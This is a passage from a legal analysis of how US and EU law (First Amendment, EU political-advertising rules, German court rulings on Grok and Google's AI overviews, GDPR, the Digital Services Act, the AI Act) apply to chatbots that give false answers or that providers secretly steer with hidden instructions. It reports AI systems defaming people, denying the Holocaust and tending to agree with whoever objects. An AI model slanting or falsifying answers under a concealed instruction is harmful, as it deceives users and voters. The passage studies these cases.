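Mendez struck down the second law under the First Amendment even though it applied only to people who acted with what defamation law calls actual malice. The law covered content that might harm a candidate's "electoral prospects", which is far broader than defamation, and Mendez thought that other speakers could usually correct a misleading video. His First Amendment ruling would help a provider that had written the falsehood itself, although his Section 230 ruling would not. A state that rewrote its deepfake law to include text would face the same First Amendment objection, and its law would affect even more ordinary political speech. A federal appeals court rejected an early challenge to Minnesota's law in 2025, but on procedural grounds.

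### Political advertising under EU law

The European Union regulates election influence partly through the Digital Services Act's duties on electoral risks and the AI Act's category for systems intended to sway votes. A separate law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and a notice of who paid and how much, and it restricts the use of personal data to target them. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

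If a party pays a provider to have its chatbot praise the party's candidate, the regulation clearly applies. It is less clear whether the regulation covers the undisclosed preference, because nobody pays. That depends on three parts of the regulation's definition.

1. Someone must prepare, publish or disseminate a message, by any means.
2. The message must be one that is normally provided for remuneration, "through in-house activities" or as part of a political advertising campaign.
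3. It must either come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or legislation.

A chatbot's answer is a message. Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising* quotes wording that lists in-house activities as an alternative to payment. Read literally, that wording covers a provider whose own staff write the instruction and whose chatbot delivers the resulting message.

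The provider could reply that the in-house phrase is meant for parties that produce their own advertisements instead of hiring an agency. Liberties (2025), a European civil liberties organization, gave that kind of example in its comments on the European Commission's draft guidance. It understood unpaid social media posts by a party's employees to be political advertising but called the wording unclear. Broadcasters feared a broader reading. The European Broadcasting Union asked whether a station that airs its own series of messages encouraging greener behaviour might be carrying out an in-house activity (Euronews, 2025). The phrase fits a provider that slants its chatbot for an election better than it fits that station, and since the third part of the definition is not limited to political actors, the in-house phrase need not be either.

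Deliberate insertion matters most in the third part. "Designed" excludes hallucinations and unintended slant, while an order to favour a candidate shortly before an election fits the term well. "Liable" means that the message must be capable of influencing voters. The regulation doesn't require an advertisement to succeed, which weakens any defence based on the tiny effect that Velez and colleagues found. Authorities must find a clear and substantial link between the message and the election, based on factors such as its content, timing and audience.

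On this reading, a preference that the provider builds in itself, without being paid to, can meet the definition. The provider's best defence is an exclusion for political opinions and other editorial content that fall under somebody's "editorial responsibility", unless a third party pays for them. Like the American press exemption, this defence would require the provider to accept responsibility for its chatbot's answers as an editor does. It is also doubtful that a company exercises editorial responsibility over millions of generated answers that it never reads. Its claim to editorial responsibility is most plausible for the few answers it has deliberately dictated.

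Even if the defence fails, the practical consequences may be modest. The duties to label advertisements and publish notices fall mainly on companies that provide advertising services to clients, and a chatbot provider promoting the candidate it prefers has no client. The limits on targeting apply more widely, and they prohibit profiling people by their political opinions to target online political advertising. A chatbot that remembers a user's politics and adjusts its praise of a candidate accordingly could break that rule even though nobody paid for the praise.

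## European liability rules: own statements and hosted content

European law, like Section 230, treats a company's own statements differently from those it only stores for others. American courts have barely begun to apply that distinction to AI answers, but German courts have done so several times since September 2025. Most of the German rulings are interim orders, which courts issue quickly to prevent further harm but which do not finally decide the case.

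### What the hosting exemption covers

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, exempts a host from liability for information that a user supplies and asks it to store. The host loses this protection if it knows of illegal content and does not quickly remove it or block access to it. If a man writes on Facebook that his neighbour is a thief, Meta can become liable by ignoring the neighbour's well-founded complaint, whereas Section 230 would still protect it. Article 6 also leaves courts free to order even an exempt host to end or prevent an infringement.

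The exemption covers only services that play a neutral part. In *Google France* (2010), a case about advertisements next to search results, the EU's Court of Justice required a host's conduct to be technical, automatic and passive. It told the French courts to consider whether Google had helped to write the advertisements. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), it held that a marketplace plays an *active role*, and loses the exemption, if it helps sellers present or promote their offers in a way that gives it knowledge of those offers or control over them. In 2021, the court decided that YouTube did not lose the exemption just because its software indexed and recommended users' videos.

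Under the DSA's preamble, the exemption also does not cover information that comes from the provider itself, including information "developed under the editorial responsibility of that provider". A newspaper, for example, is not the host of the articles on its own website.

In a chatbot conversation, the user supplies the question but not the answer. The provider could argue that the answer comes from websites, but those websites did not ask it to store anything. A better argument, at least for AI search, is that the service is still a search engine. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that search engines are usually liable for other people's content only if they know of a violation and fail to act. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the violation must also be obvious at first glance. Google has tried to bring its AI-written answers under that rule.

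### Grok's claim about Campact

On August 6, 2025, Grok gave a German user on X a list of organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. One was Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. Grok wrote that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government, but Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise's *LG Hamburg*.

In Germany, such cases start in a regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG). In September, LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop making the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges thought that users would take the answer as a statement of fact, especially since Grok describes its answers as based on facts. They held xAI responsible as the operator of the @grok account, because it had at least adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to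 show that it was true, but it submitted nothing on that point.

The order is a weak precedent. The judges decided without an oral hearing, and heise noted that xAI could contest the order and that the main proceedings were still to come. The judges also dealt with xAI's responsibility in two sentences, did not mention Article 6, and relied on the fact that Grok posts from a public account under its own name, which makes the case slightly different from one about a ChatGPT answer shown to a single user.

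### Google's overviews as Google's own content

LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, examined the question in much more detail. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher's online shop. The resulting AI overview began with "Yes" and said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

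The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and could be liable, at most, after being notified of an obvious violation. The judges disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own content. The AI had answered the question in its own words and order, ending with advice on what customers should do. Most importantly, it had made claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the result. The court therefore refused to apply the Article 6 exemption.

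The judges also explained why the lenient rule for search engines did not apply to AI overviews. A search engine cannot investigate every page it links to, and people need search engines to find anything on the internet. But they can manage without AI overviews, and Google can check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone. The lenient rule would also have left the publisher with nobody to sue if the falsehood was not obvious, since the websites had never made the claim.

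Google's lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A headline that makes sense by itself can violate someone's rights even if the article inside corrects it.

In German legal terms, Google was a *direct interferer*. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* contrasts this with an indirect interferer, such as an ordinary search engine, which is liable only after notice of a manifest infringement. The Munich judges considered whether Google might have a duty to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide because the publisher had complained. Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that the duty to check answers after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose content the answers are.

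The court prohibited eight of the ten claims on the publisher's list. It allowed the statement that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, because the statement was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publisher had not shown it to be false. It did not prohibit the tenth claim because it appeared in neither overview. By the time of the judgment, Google's AI was giving a different answer that warned users against the same confusion. The order was still necessary because Google had not signed a promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that the old claims would return.

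The injunction is not limited to Germany, but it is provisional. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that a court must review it in full proceedings unless Google accepts it as final. Google said on June 12 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No outcome was public by early December.

### The perfume case in Berlin

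Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled for Google in a case about the same feature. A perfume distributor had asked for an interim injunction under trademark and unfair competition law. When users asked for "fragrance twins", Google's overviews and its AI Mode, a version of search that answers like a chatbot, listed cheap imitations of the distributor's brands and linked to the sellers.

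EU trademark law let the distributor stop Google only if Google itself was using the brand names. This meant that Google had to control the use and that the names had to appear in its own commercial communication. The judges found that Google met neither condition. It did not steer the content of the answers or influence which sources the AI used, and only created the technical conditions for presenting what others had published. Users would understand the text as a summary of search results and would not think that Google was selling perfume.

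The unfair competition claim failed because a perfume distributor and a search engine are not competitors. Google also received no payment for the links in the AI's answers. The court rejected the application and ordered the distributor to pay the costs. This too was an interim proceeding, and no appeal is known. The distributor expressly chose not to argue that Google had ignored a complaint, so the ruling does not decide what Google must do after receiving one.

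### How far Munich and Berlin disagree

The Berlin and Munich results are compatible. Google can be the author of an overview without infringing a trademark that the overview mentions, just as a magazine that lists cheap alternatives to a famous perfume is making a statement but not using the brand to sell anything. The facts also differed, because third-party websites had published the comparisons in the Berlin case, while the worst claims in the Munich case appeared in no source.

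The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. LG Berlin II wrote that Google does not present the AI's texts as its own content and that users do not expect it to create any. It said this would hold even if the text did not refer to its sources. LG München I said nearly the opposite about the same product. The Munich court also stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court stressed that Google does not determine what a particular answer says. Both are correct, since Google designs the system but normally nobody there decides what it will say about a given perfume or publisher. The courts differ on whether designing the system is enough to make the answers Google's own content.

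Grunecker finds the Berlin view more realistic, because the AI writes a new answer each time from a user's question and outside sources. The firm argues that providers would restrict their systems too much if every answer counted as their own. TCI Law, which mostly agrees with the Munich judgment, gives an example of that danger. A provider could avoid most lawsuits by programming its AI never to say anything bad about a company, but the AI would then be useless to someone asking whether an email is a phishing attempt.

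This is a good reason for caution with accurate summaries of other people's writing. It carries less weight against the Munich judgment, since comparing the answer with the cited pages would have revealed the error. Grunecker also cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which focuses on transparency and risk management and is not based on the assumption that providers author everything their models write. But the code does not determine who is liable to a person the AI has defamed. For false claims about people, the Munich reasoning is the better guide because that court addressed who made the statement, while the Berlin court only had to decide whether Google had used a trademark.

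### Later rulings and other countries

The regional court in Aachen has since followed the Munich court in a case that closely resembles that of the named critic. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the Aachen court's order of September 24, 2026. The applicant was a doctor and former professor at a university hospital. When someone searched for his name and the German word for being suspended from work, Google's AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of this, but Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter did not help either.

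The court prohibited three versions of the answer less than four weeks after the doctor's first complaint. It relied on the Munich court's reasoning and on Google's refusal to act after two complaints. It added that Google could easily have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have recognized the error. This last argument is the weakest, since chatbots tend to agree with whoever objects, but Google could have checked in other ways, such as by reading the sources.

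A higher court has reached a similar result under unfair competition law. A consumer association sued Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, over false answers about medical specialists from the chatbot on its website. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the answers as Aesthetify's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. The ruling suggests that a company is liable for its website chatbot's answers even if AI is not its business. The ruling was not final as of June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The regional court in Frankfurt has also accepted that companies can in principle use competition law against false AI search answers, according to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*.

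Vetrugno sees these decisions as converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems produce. This fairly describes most of them, but the list omits the Berlin judgment. A Federal Court of Justice ruling on the Hamm case would carry more weight than any of the interim orders, though it would concern advertising to consumers, not personality rights.

The reported European judgments on false AI answers come mainly from Germany. Other EU countries must also apply Article 6, but each has its own defamation law, so the German orders are at most persuasive there. The first question about a chatbot referred to the EU's Court of Justice came from a Hungarian court in 2025 and concerned copyright in press articles, so a ruling would not settle who is liable for a false accusation.

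### What the provider's intent changes

German courts can prohibit a false statement without finding fault. LG München I considered it enough that a company had caused the violation or that its conduct gave reason to fear one. The order is therefore the same whether the chatbot hallucinated a criminal conviction or the provider planted it, and the victim does not need the system prompt or internal messages, which are hard to obtain in most of Europe.

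Intent matters more when the victim wants money, because German tort law normally requires intent or negligence for damages. Courts can also award compensation for injury to a person's dignity, but only for serious violations, and the degree of fault is one factor. An order from management to falsely say that someone has a criminal conviction would be strong evidence for both kinds of claim. The managers could also be prosecuted, because knowingly spreading a damaging falsehood about someone is a crime in Germany. A court can fine a provider for ignoring an injunction only if the provider is at fault, and a provider that leaves the instruction in its prompt plainly is.

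When an employee acts alone, the victim can still get an injunction against the company, because it operates the chatbot that produces the statement. A claim for damages is less certain, because German law may allow the company to defend itself by showing that it carefully selected and supervised the employee.

Deliberate steering can strengthen a provider's free-expression defence when the chatbot's answer is only an opinion. heise wrote that xAI could not rely on freedom of expression in the Campact case, but the Munich judges accepted that Google could do so in principle. They gave Google's interest little weight because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and did not express any person's belief. A provider whose management chose the chatbot's opinion of a politician could argue that the opinion did express a person's belief. That argument would support the undisclosed preference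 but not the false claim of a conviction, because the German constitution does not protect statements of fact that the speaker knows to be untrue.

### A planted instruction under the Berlin reasoning

LG Berlin II relied on the finding that Google did not steer the answers or choose their sources. The court saw no sign that Google favored its advertising customers. If Google's management had instructed the AI to recommend a particular imitation, or had restricted the AI's search to sellers who advertise with Google, Google would have supplied more than the technical framework, and this part of the reasoning would no longer hold.

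The perfume distributor might still lose, because liability under trademark law also depends on how the answer looks to an ordinary user. Users cannot see a hidden instruction and would still think they were reading a neutral summary, so a provider that successfully concealed its steering could benefit from doing so. This advantage is peculiar to trademark law and would not protect the provider from a claim that the hidden preference misled consumers.

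If the provider's management invented the named critic's conviction, the statement is the provider's own from the beginning. Courts ask whether a company has visibly adopted a statement when somebody else made it first, so that question does not arise here. The provider also cannot use Article 6, because no user supplied the accusation, and a court would not have to examine whether the provider played an active role.

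The critic's case in Germany would therefore be stronger than the doctor's in Aachen, where Google could say that its AI had muddled real reports about a real conviction. The critic would have to show that the chatbot gave the answer, for example with screenshots, and could support a denial of the conviction with a sworn statement. The provider would then have to show that the critic was convicted. In the United States, a critic who is a public figure would have to prove actual malice.

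### The source filter in three versions

If the chatbot answers with only a list of links, a filter that removes criticism of the provider's owner is hard to challenge under these rules. Each linked article is still someone else's statement, and leaving out an article does not defame anyone. The provider might lose the Article 6 exemption for the remaining articles, because it arguably took an active role by choosing them for their content, but this would matter only if one of them was unlawful.

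The legal position changes when the chatbot writes the answer. In the earlier example, the filter hid reports that a court had acquitted the owner's rival of fraud, so the chatbot told users that the rival was facing trial. Under the Munich reasoning, this is the provider's own false statement, and the rival could get an injunction. The Munich judges' proposed check would not have caught the error, because the answer agrees with every source that the filter let through. That might help a provider defend a claim for damages if it had hidden the reports by accident, but it is a weak defence if the provider hid them on purpose.

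The hardest case is an answer that is true but incomplete, such as one that says prosecutors charged the rival with fraud in March but omits the later acquittal. LG München I explained that a court can prohibit a claim made "between the lines" only if it is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it. Otherwise speakers would have to anticipate and reject every conclusion that somebody might draw. The rival could argue that anyone who reads only about the charge will conclude that the case is still open. In 2005, the Federal Court of Justice also held that courts can treat deliberately incomplete reporting as a false statement if the missing fact would have made a damaging conclusion less likely. Because the omission must be deliberate, the provider's purpose could matter even for an injunction. The rival would have to show that somebody knowingly left out the acquittal, and a filter aimed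 at criticism of the owner does not quite prove that.

Personality rights offer no remedy if the filter only protects the owner's reputation and harms nobody else's. They also offer none for the false political claim or the wrong voting date, which concern the public rather than a particular person. If the DSA addresses these dangers at all, it does so by requiring very large services to assess and reduce risks.

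### The duty to keep personal data accurate

A person named in a false answer can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires companies that process personal data to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can demand a correction, complain to a data protection authority and sue for compensation. Only human beings have these rights, so LG München I did not apply the GDPR to the two publishing companies.

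In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. A company can object that its model contains no record of the person to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority gave this view some support in 2024, when it argued that a language model does not store personal data, although it accepted that the GDPR can apply to the model's answers. The objection fails if the provider put the accusation in its system prompt, because the person's name and the false claim are then stored in plain text and the provider can easily delete them.

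The hosting exemption would not help the provider either. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided a Romanian case in which a user of an online marketplace had posted a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace could not use the exemption to escape its duties under the GDPR, even though it had not written the advertisement. A provider would also struggle to use the GDPR's exceptions for journalism to defend an accusation it had invented. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and they must consider whether the breach was intentional when setting the amount.

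## Illegal content and systemic risk under the EU Digital Services Act

Unlike personality rights and the GDPR, the DSA can apply to a false claim that names nobody, because public authorities can enforce it without a victim. It requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, public health and other public interests. Whether this duty applies to a chatbot depends on what kind of service it is and how many people in the EU use it.

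### Search engine, platform or neither

The heaviest duties apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Once a service reaches that number, the European Commission must still designate it, and it then has four months to comply. A service that loses users can also lose its designation, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

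The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and can return the results in any format. ChatGPT fits neither definition neatly, since it usually shows its answers to one person and often writes them without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) classify it as a hybrid of the two in *Between search and platform*.

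The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" but qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI had until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, so the duties on systemic risk did not yet apply to ChatGPT in early December 2026.

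According to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, there are 28 designated services. ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot among them, but the DSA also covers AI features inside a designated service. Google's AI overviews are part of Google Search, and Grok replies to posts on X. Grok also has its own website and app, which the Commission has not designated. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concludes that Grok is either part of X or one of its "related systems", which X also has to assess.

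The provider of a small chatbot such as Gab's Arya has at most the DSA's lighter duties, such as naming a contact point for the authorities. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches, "in principle, all websites", so the provider of a chatbot that consults only a dozen approved outlets could argue that the chatbot is not a search engine, however many people use it. That argument would not help a provider that excludes only a few critics of its owner.

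Designation as a search engine does not settle whether an answer is the provider's own content. The Munich court refused to apply the lenient liability rule for search engines to Google's overviews, even though Google Search had been designated since 2023. OpenAI might still cite the Commission's decision in a German court to claim that rule.

### Illegal content that names nobody

The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, as long as the national law is compatible with EU law. The same chatbot answer can therefore be illegal in one member state and lawful in another.

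A false statement, such as Holocaust denial, can be illegal even if it doesn't mention any living person. Since 1990, France has punished public denial of the Nazi crimes against humanity with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Germany allows up to five years in prison for publicly denying or playing down the Holocaust in a way that could disturb the public peace. A 2008 EU decision requires every member state to punish such denial at least when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. In the United States, the First Amendment protects Holocaust denial.

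Europe has no general ban on false history. The European Court of Human Rights refuses to protect Holocaust denial, but in 2015 it ruled that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's right to free speech by convicting him for denying that the 1915 massacres of Armenians were genocide. A government therefore could not rely on the Holocaust cases to prohibit every political falsehood.

Gab's instruction to Arya to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" comes close to ordering content that German law prohibits. Gab could argue that an answer shown to a single user is not a *public* denial. A prosecutor could respond that giving the same answer to anyone who asks amounts to addressing the public, but this argument is untested. A prosecutor would not need it for Grok's replies on X, which everyone can read.

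Criminal law usually also requires intent, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge over a hallucinated denial. The DSA defines illegal content by the information itself, regardless of the state of mind of whoever produced it. X may therefore have to treat a denial by Grok as illegal content even if no employee wanted Grok to write it.

### The French investigation

In November 2025, Grok wrote posts in French that questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Three French ministers complained to the Paris prosecutors, according to heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, said the posts could amount to racist defamation and denial of crimes against humanity.

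The prosecutors were already investigating X over its recommendation algorithm. In January 2025, a member of parliament and a senior official had each reported the algorithm's alleged use for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The member of parliament, Éric Bothorel, also complained of Musk's "personal interventions" in running the platform, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). The prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in July 2025. They searched X's Paris offices on February 3, 2026, and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for April 20, but neither appeared.

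On May 6, 2026, the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. Their statement (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine suspected offences. Several concern child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and the misuse of data. The two most relevant to steered answers are falsifying the functioning of a data processing system as an organized group, and denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok.

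The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, a step that comes before any trial. If the suspects ignore another summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). X denies any wrongdoing, and Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. In late August, Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026). No further formal step was public by early December.

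Intent is likely to be the main difficulty with the denial charge. There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to deny the Holocaust, and the word "facilitated" does not make clear who the prosecutors think denied it.

The charge of falsifying a system comes from a 1988 French anti-hacking law, which punishes anyone who hinders or distorts the functioning of a data processing system. The law does not require the system to belong to someone else. If French courts applied it to an owner who secretly changes an algorithm for political ends, a hidden instruction in a chatbot might be a crime even if every answer were true.

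That would stretch the law a long way. Owners normally decide how their own systems should work, so it is hard to call their changes distortions. Prosecutors would need some other standard of correct functioning, perhaps what the company had told its users.

### What Articles 34 and 35 require

Most deliberate steering involves lawful content, so the DSA's rules on systemic risk matter more than its definition of illegal content. A designated service goes through the following steps.

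1. It assesses its risks at least once a year, and also before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 34 covers risks that come from the service's design, its functioning or the way people use it.
2. The assessment has to address four groups of risks:
   - the spread of illegal content;
   - harm to fundamental rights, including free expression, media pluralism and consumer protection;
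   - negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
   - harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing, as well as gender-based violence.
3. Under Article 35, the company takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It may have to redesign a feature, test its algorithms or supervise its staff more closely. Closer supervision would be an obvious measure where one employee can rewrite a system prompt unchecked.
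4. An independent auditor examines the company's compliance every year at the company's expense.
5. The company publishes its assessment and the audit report, without confidential details, and keeps the supporting documents for at least three years.
6. Researchers approved by a national authority can request internal data to study systemic risks.

The Commission can demand documents, inspect offices and require explanations of how an algorithm works. It can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach.

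These duties cover accidents as well as deliberate acts. In March 2024, the Commission asked Google, Microsoft and other companies how they were handling the risks of generative AI to elections, including hallucinations. Its election guidelines, published that spring, recommend that AI answers about voting rely on official sources and that companies warn users about possible errors. A designated provider would therefore have to guard against giving voters a false election date even if the error was a hallucination.

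This system is weak because it begins with the company's own account of its risks. X has published three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, users then got Grok to alter photographs to undress the people in them, including children. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

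### The Commission's cases against X

The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023. Two years later, it fined the company €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its register of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, call this the first penalty under the DSA. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

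On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened a separate case to examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the platform. The case focuses on sexual images, although the Commission had also questioned X in September 2025 about Grok's antisemitic posts. Vergnolle reported on December 3, 2026, that the investigation was still open. The Commission has not publicly accused X of steering Grok's political answers.

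The case could still affect providers that steer their chatbots politically. If the Commission decides that X had to include Grok in its risk reports, companies could no longer leave built-in chatbots out of theirs. Vergnolle also argues that the company chose to remove Grok's safeguards or never build them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". If that is right, the Commission is already dealing with a risk that a provider knowingly accepted, though not one it set out to create.

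### Can a company mitigate a risk it wants?

Article 34 was not written to address providers that want to influence an election. Companies usually "mitigate" unwanted side effects. The article mentions intent only when it requires companies to consider "intentional manipulation of their service", and its examples, fake accounts and automated exploitation, suggest manipulation by outsiders. The Commission's case against TikTok over Romania's 2024 presidential election likewise concerns campaigns that may have exploited the platform's recommendations.

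The wording of Article 34 nevertheless covers deliberate steering of a chatbot's answers. A hidden instruction to favour a candidate is part of the service's design, and the article makes no exception for effects that the company welcomes. It would be strange if OpenAI had to protect voters from hallucinations and foreign trolls but could mislead them itself. The company could also mitigate this risk unusually easily, by deleting the instruction.

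A provider that secretly steers its chatbot's answers to help a candidate will not list this in its annual report, which makes the violation harder to discover. The law still applies, and leaving a known risk out of the assessment is itself a breach. Messages that prove the steering would also show that the company left it out on purpose. Auditors and researchers may find such evidence, especially if a chatbot's answers about one candidate suddenly change before an election.

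### Lawful slant and the charge of censorship

The more serious objection is that a slant can be entirely lawful. Under the DSA's preamble, companies should also consider lawful information, such as disinformation, that contributes to systemic risks. But the DSA does not define what harms "civic discourse". European newspapers openly support parties, which many people regard as part of civic discourse. If the Commission treated a chatbot's political preference as a danger in itself, a body led by politicians would be deciding which opinions are harmful.

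American critics make a broader version of this argument. In July 2025, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee described the DSA in a report as a foreign censorship threat to Americans' speech. On September 24, 2026, the US government asked the EU's General Court to let it support X and Musk in their challenge to the Commission's December 2025 decision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

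Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied the next day that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that it enforces those laws objectively. The Commission has also argued that the DSA does not define what is illegal and does not require companies to remove lawful content.

The charge of censorship is weak against the fine that X is challenging, because X could have redesigned its checkmarks and given researchers data without deleting any opinions. The charge is more convincing against the duty to protect civic discourse, because a company that risks a fine of up to 6% of its turnover may tone down lawful answers even if no official asks it to. Article 35 limits this danger by requiring companies to pay particular attention to fundamental rights when they choose mitigation measures. The Commission could limit it further by asking a provider to disclose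 a hidden instruction instead of telling it what its chatbot should say.

### The false political claim and the undisclosed preference

A chatbot's claim that the 2020 US election was stolen is unlikely to break any European country's law, even if the provider ordered the chatbot to make it. From January 2027, however, OpenAI would have to assess such an order as a risk to civic discourse and act to reduce that risk. Gab has too few users for this duty to apply, so it could give its chatbot Arya the same order without having to do either. That difference is reasonable for a law about dangers to society as a whole, but it leaves Arya's users with less protection against the same false claim.

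A false claim about a coming election could be illegal in some European countries. Under a 2018 French law, a judge can order measures within 48 hours against false claims that are likely to distort a national vote. The law applies from three months before the month of the election. It covers only claims that someone spreads deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means, and France's Constitutional Council has added that the falsehood must be obvious. A planted instruction in a popular chatbot could meet these conditions, although the legislature was thinking of bots and paid promotion on social networks. France elects its next president in April 2027, so the law could apply to a chatbot's answers within weeks.

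The undisclosed preference is harder to address under the Act because it involves no false statement. If the answers counted as political advertising under EU law, the missing labels could make them illegal content. Otherwise the Commission would have to show a systemic risk. Hidden steering had little effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so the Commission could not simply assume a large effect on the result. However, Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones.

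The Commission's best argument would be that the instruction is secret. Users who do not know about it cannot take it into account when they read the answer, which affects their right to receive information and their interests as consumers. The Commission would find it much harder to justify ordering the provider to praise both candidates equally, and it would lose most of its case for intervening if the provider openly advertised its chatbot as partisan.

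Users can also sue for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but slanted political answers rarely cause measurable losses, so enforcement will depend mostly on the Commission.

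## Manipulation and transparency under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain manipulative AI systems however few users they have, whereas the DSA's heaviest duties apply only to services with tens of millions of users. The ban can therefore cover a small chatbot such as Gab's Arya if its provider offers it in the EU. Breaking the ban carries the Act's highest fines. But a hidden political instruction rarely meets all the ban's conditions, because the Act works largely like a product safety law and a distorted vote is not an obvious safety problem.

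### The four conditions of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI practice if four conditions hold together.

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
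4. The result causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition of the ban. They do not bind courts. The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

The first condition is rarely hard to meet. "Use" covers the whole life of a system, so management cannot avoid the ban by adding the instruction after launch.

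Subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, work below conscious awareness. Manipulative techniques typically exploit people's biases or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission mentions chatbots as a possible case of deceptive techniques, and a falsehood planted in a chatbot's answers fits this category most easily.

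An ordinary hallucination may fall outside the ban, especially if the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. The Commission adds the condition that the system is not intended or deployed for sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. A provider that deliberately put the falsehood into the answers cannot use this exception.

Intent is enough to satisfy the third condition, but it is not necessary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses that the ban applies without intent, so it can cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate during training. However, the distortion must be substantial, and the Commission excludes lawful persuasion. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react. They need evidence that the technique can change people's behaviour, but they don't have to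 prove that it did.

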